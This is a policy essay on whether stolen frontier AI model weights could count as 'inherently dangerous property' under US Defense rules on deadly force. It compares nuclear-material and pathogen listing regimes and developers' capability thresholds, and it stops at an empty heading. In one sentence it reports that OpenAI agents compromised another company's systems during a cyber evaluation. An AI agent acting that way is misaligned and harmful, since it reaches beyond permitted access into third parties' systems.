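# Should frontier AI model weights count as "inherently dangerous property"?

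## What is "inherently dangerous property", and what would the label change for AI weights?

"Inherently dangerous property" is a category in the US military's rules on the use of force. It includes explosives, pathogens and nuclear material, and guards working under those rules may use deadly force to stop someone from stealing them. Deadly force is force that is likely to cause death or serious bodily harm, or that the user should know carries a substantial risk of it. The current rules, Department of Defense Directive 5210.56, *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016, last changed in 2020), do not mention artificial intelligence. The weights of a frontier AI model, the numbers that make it work, might still be dangerous enough to belong in the category if the model could help someone kill many people.

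Suppose an unarmed intruder is leaving a data center with a complete copy of a frontier model's weights on a drive. The intruder threatens nobody in the building. If the intruder were stealing hand grenades from a military store, a guard there could shoot when nothing less would stop the theft. Guards usually may not shoot to stop the theft of ordinary property. The Office of Naval Intelligence's *Use of Force by Security Directorate Personnel* (2001), for instance, forbids guards to fire a gun to prevent the theft or destruction of property. The weights may be worth a fortune to their developer, but that value does not determine whether a guard may shoot.

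### What the thief would have

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Like other modern AI models, it has two parts: an architecture, which is the design of the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers the calculation uses. Training adjusts the billions of weights until the model performs well. Anyone with both parts and enough computing power can run the model. Because the weights are a file, a thief can copy them without removing the original.

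Customers normally use such a model through its developer's servers. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters questions and answers for dangerous content, and monitors accounts for signs of misuse. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's machines and aren't part of the weights, so a thief doesn't face them. The model's tendency to refuse is in the weights, but further training can remove it. A theft should therefore be judged by what the model can do without safeguards.

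Publication has a similar effect. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, also affect the intruder's case. If one of them already gives a would-be attacker the same help, the stolen copy adds little danger.

The usual measure of that help is uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task, compared with the other tools that person has. A model that repeats what a textbook contains gives almost no uplift, while one that finds the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure and explains how to fix it may give a good deal. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model must receive stronger protection, but there is no agreed threshold. According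 to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal to regulate AI as the United States regulates nuclear materials and pathogens, there is no common method for identifying when an AI model becomes dangerous, and a handful of developers write their own standards.

### The definition, part by part

Under the 2016 directive, property is inherently dangerous if its possession by an unauthorized person "would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm". Whether weights could qualify depends on each part of this definition.

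The first part of the definition requires only that the person holding the property has no right to it, whoever they are and whatever they intend. This differs from the rest of the deadly-force rules. A guard who shoots in self-defense, for example, must have grounds to believe that the particular person being shot threatens someone's life. For inherently dangerous property, the Department of Defense instead judges the danger of the object, and does so in advance, so it can be lawful to shoot an unarmed intruder who is running away with it.

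Several limits remain. The guard must be preventing an "actual theft or sabotage", so a suspicion that someone plans one is not enough. The force must also be objectively reasonable, the constitutional test for police force that the Supreme Court set in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Guards must give an oral warning if the situation permits and the warning adds no unreasonable danger. They should use lesser force if it could be expected to prevent the theft or sabotage without unreasonably increasing the danger to themselves or others. In the data center, guards would normally have to shout a warning, lock the door and try to physically restrain the intruder before shooting.

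"Imminent" is the hardest word to apply to AI. The glossary describes it as "a level of certainty that something is ready to happen", and ties it to circumstances more than to a fixed period of time. The previous version, the Department of Defense's *Carrying of Firearms and the Use of Force by DoD Personnel* (2011), noted that imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. A threat can therefore be imminent even if nobody will die that day. It is also difficult to say how much certainty about a model's abilities the word requires.

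The harm must be to people's bodies. The 2011 text defined serious bodily harm as injury involving a substantial risk of death, extreme physical pain, protracted and obvious disfigurement, or the lasting loss or impairment of a limb, an organ or a mental faculty. The 2016 glossary doesn't define the term, but the wording of the test is unchanged. The requirement excludes much of what people fear from stolen weights, such as a rival company catching up, a foreign government saving years of research, or a criminal emptying bank accounts. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's ventilators could count, as could a pathogen built with the model's help.

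The Department then lists examples: portable missiles, rockets, arms, ammunition, explosives, chemical agents, biological select agents and toxins (the pathogens and poisons under the tightest federal control), and special nuclear materials (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium). It introduces the list with the words "include, but are not limited to", so the absence of weights doesn't rule them out. But everything on the list is physical, and nearly all of it injures through its own physical or chemical action, whereas weights injure people only if someone runs the model and acts on the result.

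The definition also sets no minimum amount. In the study *Understanding and Misunderstanding the Use of Deadly Force Policy*, Cornwell (1988), an Air Force security police officer, noted that guards might well not shoot someone for stealing one box of cartridges, even if the regulation allowed it, but concluded that no practical minimum could be set. The law on nuclear material uses quantities for some purposes. For weights, the equivalent would have to be a level of capability, because file size shows little about what a model can do.

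Finally, on-scene commanders decide what belongs in the class, without needing a list from Washington or an act of Congress. The Marine Corps' *Arming of Law Enforcement and Security Personnel and the Use of Force* (2013) limits this power by requiring commanders to specifically classify such property in writing, so the decision isn't left to a sentry with seconds to think. If the Department kept a copy of a frontier model on one of its bases, the commander there could in principle classify the drive as inherently dangerous property today. The commander would first have to find that the drive meets the test, and nobody has given commanders a method for applying that test to an AI model.

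Past use of local discretion gives some cause for concern. In the 1980s, Air Force guards could also use deadly force to prevent actual theft from "controlled areas", whose contents the service treated as substantially important to national security. Cornwell found that one base had listed the supply room of its liquor store as a controlled area. The Department's 1992 rules no longer had a class for property of merely "substantial importance".

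### Assets vital to national security

The directive also lets guards use deadly force to protect "assets vital to national security," a class that would fit weights better in some ways. Only the President can designate these assets, which may belong to the Department or to anyone else. The President must first determine that stealing or sabotaging them would seriously endanger a national defense mission, and also that it would put people at imminent risk of being killed or badly injured. The second condition is also the test for inherently dangerous property, but the national defense condition is additional, so it is harder for property to qualify as a vital asset.

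Special nuclear material is an example in both classes. Plutonium can be dangerous in anyone's hands and also necessary to a defense mission, so it can be guarded for both reasons. A frontier model that the armed forces relied on might also belong to both classes. A model with no part in any defense mission could qualify only as inherently dangerous property, however lethal its abilities.

The vital class can also cover information. Its examples include nuclear weapons, nuclear command and control facilities, and designated restricted areas that contain strategic operational assets, "sensitive codes" or special access programs, which are secret projects with unusually tight limits on who may know of them. Strictly, the codes are only part of what a listed area contains, but a guard there may be protecting something that matters only because of what it lets a person know or do. Model weights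 are more like that than like a crate of rockets.

Information once had broader protection. Cornwell quotes the Department's directive of 1969, as changed in 1974, which allowed deadly force against the theft of "property or information" that a commander had designated as vital to national security. The Air Force at first counted all classified information under that heading, but by 1988 it had reversed the policy. Commanders were to rely on safes, vaults and alarms, and could authorize deadly force for classified material only case by case, when no other adequate means of protection existed. Of 215 security police who took Cornwell's quiz, 20 percent still believed they could shoot to stop someone escaping with a document marked "confidential", the lowest level of classification. The Air Force's policy change is the nearest historical precedent for weights, and it counts against a blanket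 rule because the service gave up a general permission to use deadly force for classified information and made physical security the normal protection.

A third class, national critical infrastructure, covers public utilities and similar facilities that the President designates. Guards may use deadly force to prevent the sabotage or destruction of such infrastructure, but the provision doesn't cover theft. Putting a data center in this class would therefore do little to protect model weights, because the provision wouldn't authorize deadly force to stop someone from copying them.

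### From "potential danger" to "imminent threat"

The test for dangerous property used to be easier to meet. The Department of Defense's *Use of Deadly Force and the Carrying of Firearms by DoD Personnel* (1992) defined it as assets that, in unauthorized hands, "present a substantial potential danger of death or serious bodily harm to others". The same phrase appears in the older directive that Cornwell quotes. Special nuclear material was then an example of dangerous property only, and pathogens were on neither list.

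The new wording appeared between 1992 and 2005. GlobalSpec's standards catalogue entry, *Use of Deadly Force and the Carrying of Firearms by DoD Personnel* (2001), lists the directive's November 2001 reissue as "administrative", which suggests that its substance stayed the same. An Army briefing from June 2002, which the American Civil Liberties Union published as *Use of Force Briefing* (2002), still uses the 1992 categories. In June 2005, the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued standing rules on the use of force, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in redacted form under the Freedom of Information Act. Those rules include "imminent threat" in the definition, leave the classification to on-scene commanders, and override the directive's guidance on force. The Department updated the directive to match in April 2011. It also added pathogens to the dangerous class and nuclear material to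 the vital one, and kept both changes in 2016.

The two tests differ greatly when applied to AI. A model that gives real help to someone planning a biological attack presents a substantial potential danger almost by definition. It is much less clear that its theft creates an imminent threat, because the thief still has to find computers that can run the model, obtain materials, and do the work. But the Department added pathogens to the list after it had tightened the wording, even though a stolen culture also passes through several steps before it makes anyone ill. The Department evidently did not think "imminent" required immediate harm.

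### Who may shoot

The directive is an internal rule of one government department. It covers military personnel, the Department's civilian employees, and contractors who must carry firearms under a contract with the Department. Contract guards must also meet federal, state and local requirements. The 1992 version already required commanders to fit the rules for contract guards to local law. The Joint Chiefs' 2005 rules apply to contractors who do security work at the Department's installations.

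The directive does not cover a private AI company's guards. If the intruder is leaving the company's own data center, its guards have whatever rights state law gives them, mainly to defend themselves and other people. That would not change if the Secretary of Defense added "AI model weights" to the directive's list of examples. The directive would apply only where the Department's own personnel, or guards under its contracts, were protecting the weights. Sending those personnel or guards to a private site would require a separate legal basis.

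The gap matters because frontier developers are largely private companies that arrange their own security. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of these laboratories as a national security responsibility and no longer as a private business decision. One can accept that without wanting to give armed guards broader authority to use deadly force. The government could contribute intelligence, inspections or money without labeling the weights "inherently dangerous".

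### Three things a label could do

People who want the law to treat weights like plutonium may want different results. The label could permit deadly force against a thief, allow only approved people to hold or transfer the weights, or require that the weights and knowledge about them be kept secret. Later sections discuss these effects separately because a reason for one often doesn't support another.

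Existing law has separate rules for when guards may shoot to protect property, who may possess it, and whether information about it is secret. Ammunition is inherently dangerous property on a military base, and guards there may shoot to prevent its theft, yet ordinary shops sell the same cartridges and their design isn't secret. Guards may also shoot to protect plutonium, but private parties need a license to possess it, and much of the knowledge about its use in weapons is secret.

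Of the label's effects on weights, permission to use deadly force would matter least often. It applies only when a person is present and carrying something away, as in the case of the drive. If a hacker copies the same file over a network from another country, a guard has nobody to stop. The permission could also do the most harm to a single person, because it could lead to the death of an intruder, who might be a foreign agent or an employee with no idea what the file can do.

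Limits on possession would apply every day, mostly to people who haven't stolen anything. A developer might need a license to keep its own model, and so might the cloud company whose machines run it. The rules could also forbid releasing open-weight models above some level of capability, which would affect the AI industry much more than any change in how data centers are guarded.

Secrecy would go further, since it could cover the architecture, the training methods and the results of safety tests. Outsiders would need those results to check whether a model is as dangerous as the label implies.

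## How does the law decide that nuclear material and pathogens are dangerous enough?

The Defense Department's examples of inherently dangerous property include special nuclear materials and biological select agents, but the department did not decide for itself which isotopes and germs are dangerous. Congress created both classes, mainly to control who may possess such things, and civilian agencies maintain them. A class for AI weights would need a comparable basis. The pathogen list is the closer model for AI because it rests on expert judgment, while the nuclear class rests on physics and arithmetic.

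### Nuclear material

Federal rules define special nuclear material by its composition. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 74.4 Definitions* covers plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched to contain a higher share of uranium-233 or uranium-235 than occurs naturally. It does not cover ordinary uranium ore.

Under section 51 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear sites, can add materials to the legal category of "special nuclear material". The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the Commission to find that the material can release "substantial quantities of atomic energy" and that adding it serves the common defense and security. The President must then agree in writing. The decision next goes to the energy committees of Congress and can take effect after thirty days of session, unless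 the committees waive the delay.

Because the Commission must make the finding about atomic energy, it can't add something to the class merely because it is secret, expensive or useful to a bomb designer. It therefore couldn't add AI weights, even if a model gave excellent advice on building a bomb.

Special nuclear material gets the strictest protection only in large enough quantities. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.2 Definitions* classes plutonium, uranium-233, and the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as "strategic" special nuclear material. It also sorts nuclear material into three categories. The limits for a store that holds only one kind of material are as follows.

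| Category | Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | Plutonium or uranium-233 | Uranium-235, enriched to less than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5,000 g or more | 2,000 g or more | No quantity qualifies |
| II | Over 1,000 g, up to the Category I line | Over 500 g, up to the Category I line | 10,000 g or more, if enriched to at least 10% |
| III | Over 15 g, up to 1,000 g | Over 15 g, up to 500 g | Over 1,000 g but under 10,000 g, if enriched to at least 10%; 10,000 g or more, if enriched to less than 10% |

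For a mixed store, the Category I line comes from a formula:

formula grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

A bomb needs less plutonium or uranium-233 than uranium-235, so each gram of either counts as 2.5 formula grams. If a vault holds 3,000 grams of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, and 700 grams of plutonium, the total is 3,000 + 2.5 × 700, or 4,750 formula grams, which is 250 short of the 5,000 needed for Category I. Another 100 grams of plutonium would bring the vault to that threshold, although it would hold only 3,800 grams of uranium-235 and plutonium combined.

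The vault was already dangerous before those last 100 grams. It was well inside Category II, which starts at 1,000 grams under a formula that multiplies plutonium by 2 instead of 2.5. The law needs a fixed point at which protection becomes stricter, and two inspectors with good scales will agree on whether a vault has reached it.

These figures are in force as of July 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is revising its security rules and published its proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), in June. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026), the proposal would replace prescriptive physical security requirements with performance-based criteria, which set the result a site's protection must achieve and leave more of the method to its operator. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking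 Timeline* (2026) gives January 12, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

### When Energy Department guards may shoot

The Energy Department ties its armed guards' use of deadly force to these categories. Under section 1047.7 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the guards may use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft of special nuclear material from a place or shipment "where Category II or greater quantities are known or reasonably believed to be present". They may do so only if lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be tried. The section does not define Category II in grams. The Commission's figures apply to its own licensees, so they are only a guide to the scale.

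The quantity threshold applies to what a building or truck holds, so a guard has to know or reasonably believe that it holds enough plutonium, but doesn't have to guess how much a thief is carrying. Specialists measure the material beforehand, which leaves the guard to decide in the moment whether force is necessary. The section sets no quantity for nuclear weapons.

The Defense Department's definition of inherently dangerous property has no such minimum, so the Energy Department's rule is the more exact model for a threshold. The Energy Department's guards protect classified matter as well as nuclear weapons and material, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 10.1047.2 Scope*, but the rule's deadly-force section doesn't mention theft of classified matter. A guard could still shoot in self-defense during such a theft, but not just because the document was secret, even if it described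 how to build a weapon. Weights would therefore have to qualify as dangerous for some reason other than being secret information, much as they would under the Air Force policy of the 1980s.

### How a pathogen gets on the list

The U.S. Code's *§ 262a. Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services to list every biological agent and toxin that "has the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". Mass would be a poor measure of that threat, because a gram of one virus may be far more dangerous than a kilogram of another.

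The Secretary must consider the effect of exposure on human health, how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people, and whether drugs and vaccines work against it. The Secretary may add any criteria that seem appropriate, and must consult other federal departments and scientific experts. The statute gives no formula for combining these criteria.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) breaks these criteria into smaller questions. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024), the Federal Register notice of the most recent changes, includes questions about what share of patients die, how stable the agent is in air, how easily someone could produce or genetically alter it, and how heavily an outbreak would burden hospitals. The Department of Agriculture keeps its own list of threats to animals and plants, and the two departments share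 responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals. Their joint Federal Select Agent Program regulates 63 agents and toxins, including the causes of anthrax and smallpox.

Listing an agent triggers controls on its possession. Laboratories must register and show a lawful purpose, the Attorney General checks the people who will have access, and a laboratory must promptly report any theft or loss. The statute also requires security to match the risk and requires the Secretary to keep agents available for legitimate research. These rules apply after a finding of *potential* threat, a lower standard than the Defense Department's "imminent threat".

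A smaller group, Tier 1, receives stronger protection. Under Executive Order 13546, Tier 1 agents pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and have the most significant potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. An agent can therefore be in Tier 1 mainly because of the economic damage it could cause. A class meant to justify deadly force would have to exclude economic damage as a reason for inclusion.

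HHS moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1 in the 2024 review. It estimated that the virus kills 40 to 100 percent of people who fall ill and that the infectious dose ranges from ten to ten million infectious units, depending on the route of infection. Nine of the ten commenters opposed the change, most because they saw no sufficient reason to single out Nipah from other very dangerous viruses. HHS went ahead, citing the virus's transmission between people, the low dose needed to infect someone, and the severity of the illness. HHS could decide despite such wide estimates because even the lowest estimated death rate was alarming.

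Because toxins can't reproduce, laboratories may hold small amounts of some of them without coming under the rules. In 2024 HHS raised the limit for one group, the short paralytic alpha conotoxins, from 100 to 200 milligrams. It relied on Department of Homeland Security modeling of what attackers could do with different amounts in food or air. Viruses and bacteria have no comparable allowance, since a laboratory can grow more from a tiny sample.

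### How a pathogen comes off the list

The Secretary must review and republish the list at least every two years. The CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), for instance, added the original SARS virus and two others and removed some existing entries.

The clearest recent example of removal is three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect cattle, bison and other animals and sometimes people. HHS asked for public comment in March 2020 and received 335 responses, of which 325 favored removing at least one species. A government advisory committee reviewed the responses in seven meetings that year. HHS removed all three species because the disease rarely kills people, rarely spreads between them, and responds to antibiotics. Researchers and ranchers had also complained that the controls were holding back work on vaccines and tests.

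The Agriculture Department removed the same bacteria in a companion rule, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024). It also removed African horse sickness virus, although one commenter objected that the virus kills many horses and that no vaccine is available in the United States. The Service agreed that the disease was deadly, but replied that the likelihood of someone using an agent as a weapon also matters under the law. The virus spreads through biting insects, so an attacker would have trouble infecting many horses.

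Since 2018 the Agriculture Department has also had to consider whether listing an agent would substantially harm research on the disease it causes, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of not listing it. This criterion would be useful for AI too, because people who test models or build defenses against them need access to capable ones.

An agent can stay in Tier 1 for reasons other than its danger. In 2024, HHS proposed removing the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1 while keeping the toxin there. It agreed that the bacteria did not meet the Tier 1 standard, and nine of fourteen commenters supported the change. But laboratories warned that separate rules for the bacteria and the toxin would be confusing, and HHS left both in Tier 1. Avoiding confusion may be a sensible aim for a laboratory's paperwork, but it would be a poor reason to keep an item in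 a class that guards may kill to protect.

### Would weights fit either pattern?

The nuclear and pathogen systems differ, but both rely on properties that specialists can measure or assess, and both express the results as a quantity or a list of names that other people can apply. Each also has a named body that decides, a record of its reasons, and a way for an item to leave the class or drop to a lower category.

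The hardest part of these rules to adapt to model weights is identifying the dangerous property. Plutonium has the same properties in any laboratory, but a test of an AI model shows only what the testers managed to get it to do. Better instructions, extra software tools or further training may bring out more. Nothing in a weights file corresponds to the mass of uranium-235, and counting copies wouldn't help, because a thief with one copy can make as many as the available storage will hold, much as someone with a small sample of a virus can grow more.

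Experts could still judge a model as they judge a pathogen, by considering several factors together. These might include how much the model helps with the hardest step of an attack, how much skill and computing power the user would need, and whether defenses exist. The case of African horse sickness suggests that a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge shouldn't be enough by itself. If other obstacles make an attack unlikely, the score is weak evidence that a theft would be dangerous.

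Availability elsewhere would need to count for more with AI weights than it has with pathogens, because it determines how much danger a theft adds. Commenters pointed out that *Brucella* exists all over the world whatever American laboratories do, but HHS based its decision on deaths, transmission and treatment. A statute modeled on the pathogen law would let regulators consider availability under "any other criteria", though it would be safer to require them to.

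Guards could apply a list of named models fairly easily. If the rule followed the Energy Department's and covered any room known to contain a listed model, they would not need to understand the model or even examine the drive. Altered copies would be harder to handle, because further training can change much of a file while preserving its dangerous abilities, or remove those abilities while changing little of the file.

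Pathogen lists have the same weakness. The National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) recounts a federal advisory board's concern that natural variation and genetic modification make it unclear which organisms any list of names covers. In the 2024 review, a commenter asked for a tiered, risk-based program to replace the list. HHS replied that the statute requires a list, but said it might consider more tiers.

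The existing rules deal with part of the problem by covering every virus in the genus *Ebolavirus*, including separate strains, and certain hybrids made by deliberately combining parts of two coronaviruses. They exclude the milder of the two main variants of monkeypox virus, but treat a sample as a select agent when nobody knows which variant it contains. An AI rule could likewise treat any copy derived from a listed model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. This would be easy to apply and would catch disguised copies, but it would also cover many harmless ones. Covering harmless copies is easier to accept in a licensing rule than in a rule that permits shooting.

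Theft of model weights would also be harder to notice. Nuclear sites compare the amount of material their records show with the amount they can physically measure. If a plant starts with 40 kilograms, receives 10 and ships 15, it should have 35. If it measures only 34, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the same check would find nothing missing. Nuclear rules make an exception for some items that are too large or heavy to remove unnoticed, such as a sealed item weighing 50 kilograms or more, but a drive holding a model is small and light enough to carry off.

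Neither the Commission nor HHS could simply add model weights to its class, because the Commission needs a material that releases atomic energy and HHS's list is for biological agents and toxins. A new AI agency could still give reasons for its decisions, as they do. The select-agent program publishes its list and explains changes to it, while the statute keeps the security arrangements of particular laboratories out of public records. Similarly, the AI agency could name a model and explain its finding but withhold the exact questions that produced dangerous answers.

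Model weights would have to come off the list much faster than pathogens do. A company can move uranium into a lower category by diluting it, without any change to the law, but the *Brucella* species had to wait from March 2020 until January 2025, even though the list is supposed to be reviewed every two years. In that time a frontier model can become ordinary, and anyone may be able to download something better. If the old model were still listed, guards could use deadly force to protect it based on a finding of danger that was years out of date.

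## Which AI capability thresholds exist, and could any serve as the legal line?

AI developers have written capability thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written broader ones. None could serve unchanged as the legal line for inherently dangerous property. The developers' biological thresholds come closest because they describe models that could help someone kill people, but each developer decides whether its own models have reached them. Thresholds based on the number of calculations used in training are the only ones as exact as a limit set in grams of plutonium, but that number is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

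### RAND's five security levels

Developers often describe how well they protect model weights using a scale developed by RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND ranked security by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
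| 2 | A professional making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state cyber agency |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

The steps between RAND's attacker levels are large. A level 2 attacker is roughly one skilled person with a few weeks and $10,000, while a level 5 attacker has about a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

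Nevo (2025) wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the strongest states. The essay reprints RAND's list of ways to steal weights, sorted into nine groups. Only one group concerns physical access to machines, and it includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. The others include stolen passwords, unpatched software, bribery and tampered equipment, which armed force usually can't stop.

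Nevo also proposed that the Defense or Energy Department lead construction of government-owned level 5 data centers. The Defense Department would help with physical security. If the department's own guards protected such a site, its rules on deadly force would apply there.

### What the developers' thresholds describe

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and counts capability thresholds and the security of weights among the elements they share. The table covers the main thresholds in the policies of three leading developers: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 8, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026).

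| Threshold | Ability that triggers it | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Anthropic's existing "ASL-3" protections; for the whole industry, precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | At least ASL-3; for the whole industry, roughly level 4 |
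| Anthropic: automated research | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research; for the whole industry, roughly level 4 |
| OpenAI: "High" in biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | OpenAI's "High" security standard |
| OpenAI: "Critical" in cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction | Stricter controls during development, including stronger weight protection and encryption |
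| OpenAI: "Critical" in AI self-improvement | Fully automates AI research | Safeguards during development as well as at release |
| Google: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2 with extra measures ("2+") |
| Google: cyber | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
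| Google: faster AI research | Has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Level 3 |
| Google: automated AI research | Does the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost | Level 4 |

Anthropic's policy, unlike OpenAI's, has no separate cyber threshold. A law that relied on each developer's own thresholds could therefore protect the weights of a model with dangerous hacking skills if OpenAI developed it but not if Anthropic did, even though the weights would be equally dangerous to the public.

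The biological thresholds fit the Defense Department's definition best. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons specifies the user, someone with perhaps an undergraduate science degree, and the harm, a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Its threshold for novel weapons specifies a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates, and an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Under either threshold, a court would still have to decide how much help is "significant".

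Another difficulty is that the companies measure added harm against fixed baselines, which help show how much total risk AI has created but not how much danger one theft would add. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. OpenAI compares the help a novice would get from a model with the help available from 2021 tools. Google partly allows for this problem, because it may accept weaker security if comparable public models have weaker protection.

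The research thresholds fit the definition worst. Anthropic illustrates its second test of automated research with developers who normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold yearly gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' gains into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A company could measure this fairly carefully, but it could not tell from the result who might die.

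Google worries that a thief could use such a model to quickly build much more powerful ones, before society had a defense. That could be a serious danger, but it would still require further research after the theft, with a great deal of computing power, and then someone would have to misuse the result or lose control of it. The Defense Department requires an imminent threat, and a danger that depends on all these later steps is hard to call imminent.

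A law could not solve this by covering every model that needs level 4 security, because security levels don't rank models by lethality. Google recommends level 2+ for a model that helps make biological weapons and level 4 for one that automates AI research. It reasons that the people who would gain most from help with biological weapons are unlikely to be capable of stealing the weights. For cyber models, it accepts that states might want the weights but expects automated defenses to limit the damage, and it considers the harm stronger security could do to innovation. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a security level, but a level 4 rule would cover the research model and leave out the one that helps make weapons.

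### Who decides, and on what evidence

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the risk. OpenAI's leaders can reject recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google leaves the decision to what it calls the appropriate governance function.

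None of these companies has fixed a test score that determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show this. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert levels meant to flag a model before it reaches the threshold. Its testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that a real attacker might add. Google also concedes that its assessments often involve subjective judgment.

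On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capability. It tightened protection of the model's weights and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra "may" have reached that level.

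*Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reported OpenAI's conclusion that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had run further tests, including expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but the announcement did not say how many. A company can use a vague threshold to decide when to add security, but defense lawyers would attack that vagueness if a guard had shot someone.

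Two days later, OpenAI released the model to the public (*Safety overview*, 2026), having judged that refusals, filters and monitoring reduced the risk enough. That judgment applies to customers, not to a thief who holds the weights, so the Critical rating is the relevant one for a legal line on theft.

"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker basis for a legal class than "meets the threshold". A finding that a model meets the threshold requires positive evidence that it has the dangerous ability, whereas a developer may be unable to rule out that ability partly because its tests are limited. Worse tests would therefore bring more harmless models into the class.

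Developers have good reason to add protections when they can't rule out that a model has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. If the precaution proves unnecessary, the company has lost some money and time. A legal designation that allows deadly force should require stronger evidence, because a mistaken one could get an intruder killed.

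### Developers keep revising the thresholds

Anthropic has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The May 2025 version required ASL-3 safeguards before Anthropic could deploy or store a model that passed certain thresholds. The original version committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

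The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. The level 4 security in the table is a recommendation for the industry, and the company does not promise to meet it alone. Anthropic argues that a careful developer who stops while others continue may leave the world less safe. That may be right as company strategy, but a legal class would need a fixed level of protection to apply automatically when a model crosses a threshold, and this version no longer provides that.

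Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI, too, was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Its agents had compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. The published plans focus more on what a model might do by itself during training, while the older framework concentrated on release decisions.

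In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework. It hopes to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptably low, but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff, and release. Staged safeguards help decide what a model may do next, but once the model has a dangerous capability, theft of its weights is equally dangerous at any stage.

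The company has since called for thresholds that all leading developers would share. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the December proposal leaves the exact threshold open but suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity could help show when a model is generally more capable, but not whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

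Anthropic's board can change its safety policy after a proposal from two executives, which is far easier than adding a substance to the class of special nuclear material. Frequent revision is reasonable for a safety policy in a new field, but if the law adopted a developer's thresholds "as amended", the company's board could change when guards may use deadly force.

### Thresholds in state and European law

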